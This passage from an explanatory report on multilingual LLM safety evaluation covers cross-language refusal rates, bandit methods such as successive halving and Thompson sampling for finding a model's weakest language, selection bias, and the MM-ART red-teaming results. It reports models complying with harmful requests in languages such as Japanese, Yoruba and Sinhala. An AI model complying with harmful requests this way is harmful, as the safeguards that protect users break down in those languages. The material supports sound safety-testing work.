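Nobody has measured this correlation for refusal, but Aziz and colleagues' high tier suggests that it can be strong. Eight of the ten languages are Indo-European, and Qwen's refusal rates in those eight range only from 85.1% to 89.5%. This is about as much variation as we would expect from chance alone if the true rate were the same in all eight and each had its own set of 572 requests. The prediction interval from the eight is 85% to 88%, but Qwen's rates in the other two languages, Chinese and Japanese, are both about 81%.

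Shared ancestry may not explain the similarity. Sinhala is also Indo-European, and Qwen refused only 41.4% of harmful requests in it. Swahili and Yoruba are both Niger-Congo languages, but their refusal rates differ by about 20 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma and 18 in Llama. The eight European languages also have a great deal of text, much of it on similar subjects, and developers may have included several of them in safety training. Similarities in refusal rates may therefore depend more on training data than on ancestry.

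A tester should allow for tier when measuring the correlation within language families. Otherwise, a resemblance that comes from having similar amounts of text would look like an effect of ancestry. The model can include an effect for each family as well as each language, but estimating both requires at least two tested languages in several families. A sample with one language per family avoids most of the dependence but cannot measure it.

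### Why the worst language has no limit

A prediction interval covers one new language, and the zero-collapse formula covers the share of languages where refusal collapses. Neither puts a bound on how badly the model does in its worst language. If refusal collapses in just one of 7,000 languages, a random sample of 59 will miss it more than 99% of the time. A tester would have to sample 6,650 languages to have a 95% chance of finding it.

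A tester can estimate the refusal rate for the worst language by assuming a shape for the whole distribution, including the tail, where the most extreme languages lie. If Gemma's true refusal rates in the low tier follow a normal distribution with the average and spread estimated above, the lowest of 100 such languages would typically be near 45%, and the lowest of 1,000 near 37%. But if 5% of low-tier languages form a separate group in which Gemma never refuses, perhaps because its training data contained almost none of their text, the worst rate would be zero. A random sample of six languages would miss that group 74% of the time, so six results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

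Higgins and colleagues discuss Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average, whatever the distribution. They consider the resulting intervals impractically wide, and the inequality still allows 5% of the values to lie anywhere. It also requires knowing the standard deviation across all the languages, including the untested ones. With the 2.0 points estimated from Gemma's high tier, the lower limit would be 85.5%, and five of the six low-tier languages score below that.

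## Searching for the weakest language

Testing a sample of languages cannot put a bound on how badly a model might do in its worst language, but an evaluator can still search for that language. With a list of candidate languages and a fixed number of test prompts, the evaluator tries to find the language with the highest compliance rate, since a determined adversary would choose it.

Statisticians call this kind of problem best-arm identification, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player with a limited number of pulls wants to find the machine that pays out most often. In a safety test, each language is a machine, each prompt is a pull, and each compliant answer is a payout.

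### How searching differs from estimating

Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, treat estimating the rate in every group and identifying the most extreme group as separate tasks. They studied the accuracy of classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to compliance rates in different languages. To estimate every rate as accurately as possible overall, the number of prompts in language $l$ should be proportional to

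$$\sqrt{p_l\,c_l\,(1-c_l)}$$

where $p_l$ is the language's share of speakers and $c_l$ its compliance rate. Suppose three languages have equal numbers of speakers and compliance rates of 5%, 50% and 95%. The formula gives them 23%, 53% and 23% of the prompts. The language with 95% compliance gets no more than the one with 5%, because the results in both are fairly predictable.

An evaluator searching for the weakest language would instead soon stop testing the language with 5% compliance and use the remaining prompts on the other two until it was clear which was worse. Nobody knows the rates in advance, so the evaluator has to decide where to test next from the results so far.

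### Successive halving

One simple way to do this is successive halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed for a fixed budget. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used it to choose settings for training machine-learning models. Applied to languages, it works like this:

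1. Divide the budget equally between rounds. The number of rounds is $\log_2 n$ for $n$ languages, rounded up.
2. Send the same number of prompts in every language still on the list.
3. Rank the languages by their compliance rates over all the prompts so far, and drop the safest half.
4. Repeat with the remaining languages until only one is left.

With 16 languages and 640 prompts, there are four rounds of 160 prompts each.

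| Round | Languages tested | New prompts in each | Total so far in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

Equal allocation would give every language 40 prompts. Suppose the true compliance rate is 50% in one language, 40% in another and 10% in the other 14. Equal allocation would identify the weakest language about 82% of the time, and when it was wrong, it would nearly always choose the language with the 40% rate. Successive halving would be right about 95% of the time. Equal allocation would need about 140 prompts per language, or some 2,250 in total, to do as well.

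The weak point of successive halving is the first round, where each language gets only 10 prompts instead of 40. In this example, the weakest language would be dropped then less than 1% of the time. But if its true rate were 20% and the other 15 languages had 10%, the risk would be about 22%. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving can't do much worse than equal allocation, which doesn't guarantee that it always does better. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) shows that every method has some chance of choosing wrongly when the budget is fixed. An evaluator can instead set a maximum chance of error and keep testing until the results meet it, but can't know in advance how many prompts that will take.

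When refusal collapses in one language, the gap between it and the others is often so large that a few prompts are enough to find it. In Wang and colleagues' test of Llama, ten prompts per language would almost always have identified Yoruba as the weakest language, with or without halving. An evaluator mainly worried about collapse should therefore use a small budget to test more languages. At ten prompts each, 640 prompts would cover 64 languages.

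However, prompts are only part of the cost. Each language also needs translations and a judge that its speakers have checked, and dropping the language after one round doesn't recover the money spent on them.

Ji and colleagues use a more flexible method, Thompson sampling. The evaluator keeps a range of plausible compliance rates for each language, draws one rate at random from each range, and sends the next prompt in the language with the highest draw. The evaluator then uses the result to update that language's range. If every rate is considered equally likely at the start, a language with six compliant answers out of ten has a range centred on about 58%, while one with none out of ten has a range centred on about 8%. The second language will rarely get the next prompt, but it stays on the list, so later prompts can correct misleading early results.

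The drawback is that someone has to judge each answer before the next prompt is sent, which is awkward if the judges are people. Halving lets them judge the answers in four batches.

Both methods treat languages as independent. A more elaborate version could test Bashkir sooner after finding a high rate in Tajik, or use a proxy such as data size to decide which candidates to test first.

### Why the highest rate is usually too high

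Suppose 20 languages all have a true compliance rate of 10%, and each gets 50 prompts. If the results vary independently, the highest observed rate will average about 18.5% by chance alone. The language with that rate would seem nearly twice as bad as the rest, even though all 20 have the same true rate.

This selection bias grows with the number of languages. With 100 languages and 50 prompts in each, the highest rate would average about 22%. More prompts reduce the bias. With 500 prompts in each of the 20 languages, the highest rate would average about 12.5%.

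*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses the same bias in business experiments, where a company tries several options and adopts the one with the best result. It distinguishes two easily confused errors. For languages, the first is the gap between the observed rate of the language that tested worst and that language's true rate. The second is the gap between the same observed rate and the true rate of the language that is actually worst.

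| Language | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% |
| B | 35% | 45% |

The search picks B. B's observed rate is 10 points above its true rate and 5 points above the true rate of A, which is the highest. B's true rate is therefore 5 points below A's, and Berman and colleagues call this difference regret.

The remedy is to use fresh prompts to retest the language that looked weakest, and to report only the new result. In the example with 20 equal languages, 200 fresh prompts would give a rate of around 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The prompts have to be new because reusing a request that happens to be unusually hard to refuse in that language would raise the rate again.

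A retest of B would give about 35%, which is accurate for B but lower than the true maximum. The highest rate in the original search therefore tends to overstate the worst true rate on the list, while the retested rate tends to understate it because the search may have picked the wrong language. The evaluator can reasonably say that at least one language is about as bad as the retest shows.

Statistical corrections can replace a retest. In cross-fitting, the evaluator picks the winner using half the prompts and measures its rate on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected figure was good enough when they differed a lot. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes another correction, which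 adds some randomness to the choice of winner. A retest is easier to explain, and it is practical here because it covers only one language.

Retesting with fresh prompts doesn't correct a judge's errors. Suppose again that all 20 languages have a true rate of 10%, and that the judge recognises 95% of compliant answers. It mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance in 19 languages but 30% in the last one. The measured rate is then 11.3% in the 19 languages and 36.5% in the last. A search for the weakest language will almost certainly select the last one, and a retest with the same judge will repeat the error. Speakers of the selected language therefore need to read a sample of the answers before anyone reports that safety collapses in it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that human labels took precedence over the AI judge's whenever the two conflicted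 in the government institutes' ten-language exercise.

### What published automated tests have searched

Automated red-teaming uses one model to probe another for unsafe answers. Most multilingual versions test languages the researchers chose beforehand. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists several versions and describes none as using early results to decide which languages to test next.

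The best-known example is MM-ART, which Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) developed at Amazon and describe in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. They tested six models from 2024 in seven languages, using 1,485 conversation openings. An automated tester adapted each conversation to the model's replies for five turns, but every language got the same openings and so an equal share of the testing. The attack success rate is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response, so it is higher than a compliance rate for single requests.

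| Language | Average of six models | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral Large 2 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.9% | 27.0% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 44.7% | 29.3% | 37.7% | 48.2% |
| French | 48.5% | 31.4% | 41.9% | 50.3% |
| German | 53.0% | 34.6% | 45.2% | 52.3% |
| Arabic | 59.0% | 45.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% |
| Hindi | 65.8% | 51.5% | 56.9% | 63.1% |
| Japanese | 71.1% | 65.4% | 58.2% | 60.9% |

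Japanese had the highest rate in five of the six models, and Hindi in the sixth, Command R+. Japanese is in the high tier by its share of Common Crawl, so an evaluator who searched only low-resource languages would have missed this weakness. But MM-ART included no low-tier languages, so each of these models may well have a worse language.

For Mistral Large 2, the three highest rates are within 1.3 points of each other, so which language ranks first could easily be due to chance. This hardly matters for judging the risk, because choosing the wrong one of the three would understate the highest rate only slightly.

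The paper's most quoted figure is that models show up to 195% more vulnerabilities in languages other than English. This compares Japanese after five turns (62%) with English after one turn (21%), averaged over the four larger models, so it combines the effects of language and conversation length. In conversations of the same length, Japanese was about 60% to 70% worse than English, at 34% versus 21% after one turn and 62% versus about 36% after five. The published average of 68.5% for languages in non-Latin scripts leaves out Arabic, which would lower it to 65.3%.

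Singhania and colleagues checked how translation and judging affected their results. In four languages, human and machine translations of the opening prompts gave rates that differed by less than five points. In Bengali, the only low-resource language of the four, machine translation gave the lower rate, perhaps because it lost some of the meaning.

The choice of judge mattered far more. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, gave rates of unsafe responses four to five times lower than the main judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a manual review suggested that it missed many unsafe responses. Both judges rated non-Latin-script languages less safe than Latin-script ones. A search may therefore identify the right group of languages even when its rates are badly wrong.

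*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also tested a fixed set of 18 languages, grouped into four resource tiers. Safety changed sharply between the second and third tiers in every model tested. An evaluator could use this result to plan a search by choosing more candidate languages from the third and fourth tiers.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive system from Microsoft Research that comes closer to a true search. The system uses Thompson sampling to run a larger share of its tests in risk categories where a model has already failed. Language is only one of several features that it varies to keep the tests diverse. For every model that also had results from a fixed set of prompts, the system found failures at a higher rate than the fixed set did. Replacing the risk categories with languages would be a natural next step, but the advantage might not carry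 over.

### What a search can and can't show

If an evaluator finds a language that seems weak, and a retest and a check by speakers confirm the result, that proves a weak language exists. The proof holds even if the evaluator went looking for such a language, because one example is enough.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that its value depends on two probabilities: $q_1$, the chance that the procedure would report a fault if one existed, and $q_0$, the chance that it would report one anyway. A failed search multiplies the odds that a fault exists by

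$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that refusal collapses in some language. The search would find such a language 95% of the time if it were on the list, and would raise a false alarm 1% of the time if there were none. If the list is certain to include any such language, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a collapse from 50% to about 5%. If the list has only a one-in-ten chance of including it, the chance of finding it, $q_1$, falls to 9.5%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a collapse only to about 48%. Testing more prompts would barely change the 48%, because the search can't find a language that isn't on the list.

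Translation software often limits that list. Amazon Translate, which MM-ART used, supported 75 languages, about 1% of the world's total. Even in those languages, poor translation can hide a weakness. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, notes that automated systems lack the idioms and cultural knowledge needed to write realistic tests, and that human red-teamers for these languages are scarce.

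The result also depends on what the search counts as a failure. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that when models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave fewer harmful answers to translated requests, they also understood the requests less well and often failed at the task. A search for harmful answers may miss such a language, even though a more capable version of the model could be dangerous in it. A search that counts anything other than a refusal as a failure may choose the same language because the model answers in gibberish.

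Even in well-studied languages, red-teaming regularly misses failures that appear after release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). An evaluator who searches for a weak language and finds none should therefore publish the languages tested, the number of prompts in each, and how large a weakness the search would probably have found. The evaluator can estimate that size by running the search on a model with a known weak language and counting how often it finds that language.

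### Whether search should replace sampling

The argument for relying on search alone is strongest for the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons, where the worst language matters more than the average. For these harms, prompts that confirm a model refuses in German and French are mostly wasted. Kaur also calculates that a search can be far more informative than a benchmark. In an illustrative case, a search procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one run finds nothing, that is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts.

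But search results are a poor basis for estimating the risk to ordinary users. In the example with 16 languages, the true average compliance rate is 14.4%, but successive halving sends almost half its 640 prompts in the two worst languages, so about 26% of all answers would be compliant. The CART team likewise says its results describe what the tests discovered, not how often failures occur in use.

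Search results are also hard to compare over time. If an evaluator finds a 50% failure rate in one version of a model and a 30% rate in the next, the model may have improved, or the second search may have missed the worst language. Testing the same sample of languages with the same prompts each time avoids that problem.

Neither approach shows which languages or harms are missing from the test. According to Gaikwad, automation is good at searching a fixed list efficiently, but extending the list usually takes people who know the places where a model is used. He compares the problem to pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More measurements on light-skinned people would not have revealed this. For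 the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum wants native speakers to do adversarial testing in their own languages.

The view that both methods are needed is therefore more convincing, and the two can share some prompts. If the evaluator draws the 16 languages at random, the first round of halving is also a small representative sample, with ten prompts in every language. The evaluator can use those 160 prompts to estimate the average over the 16 languages to within about five points, as long as they are kept separate from the later rounds. An estimate for the full list from which the 16 were drawn would be less precise, because the languages themselves vary. The evaluator can then add languages that speakers or earlier tests suggest are weak, include them only in the search, and set aside enough prompts to retest the language that the search identifies as weakest.
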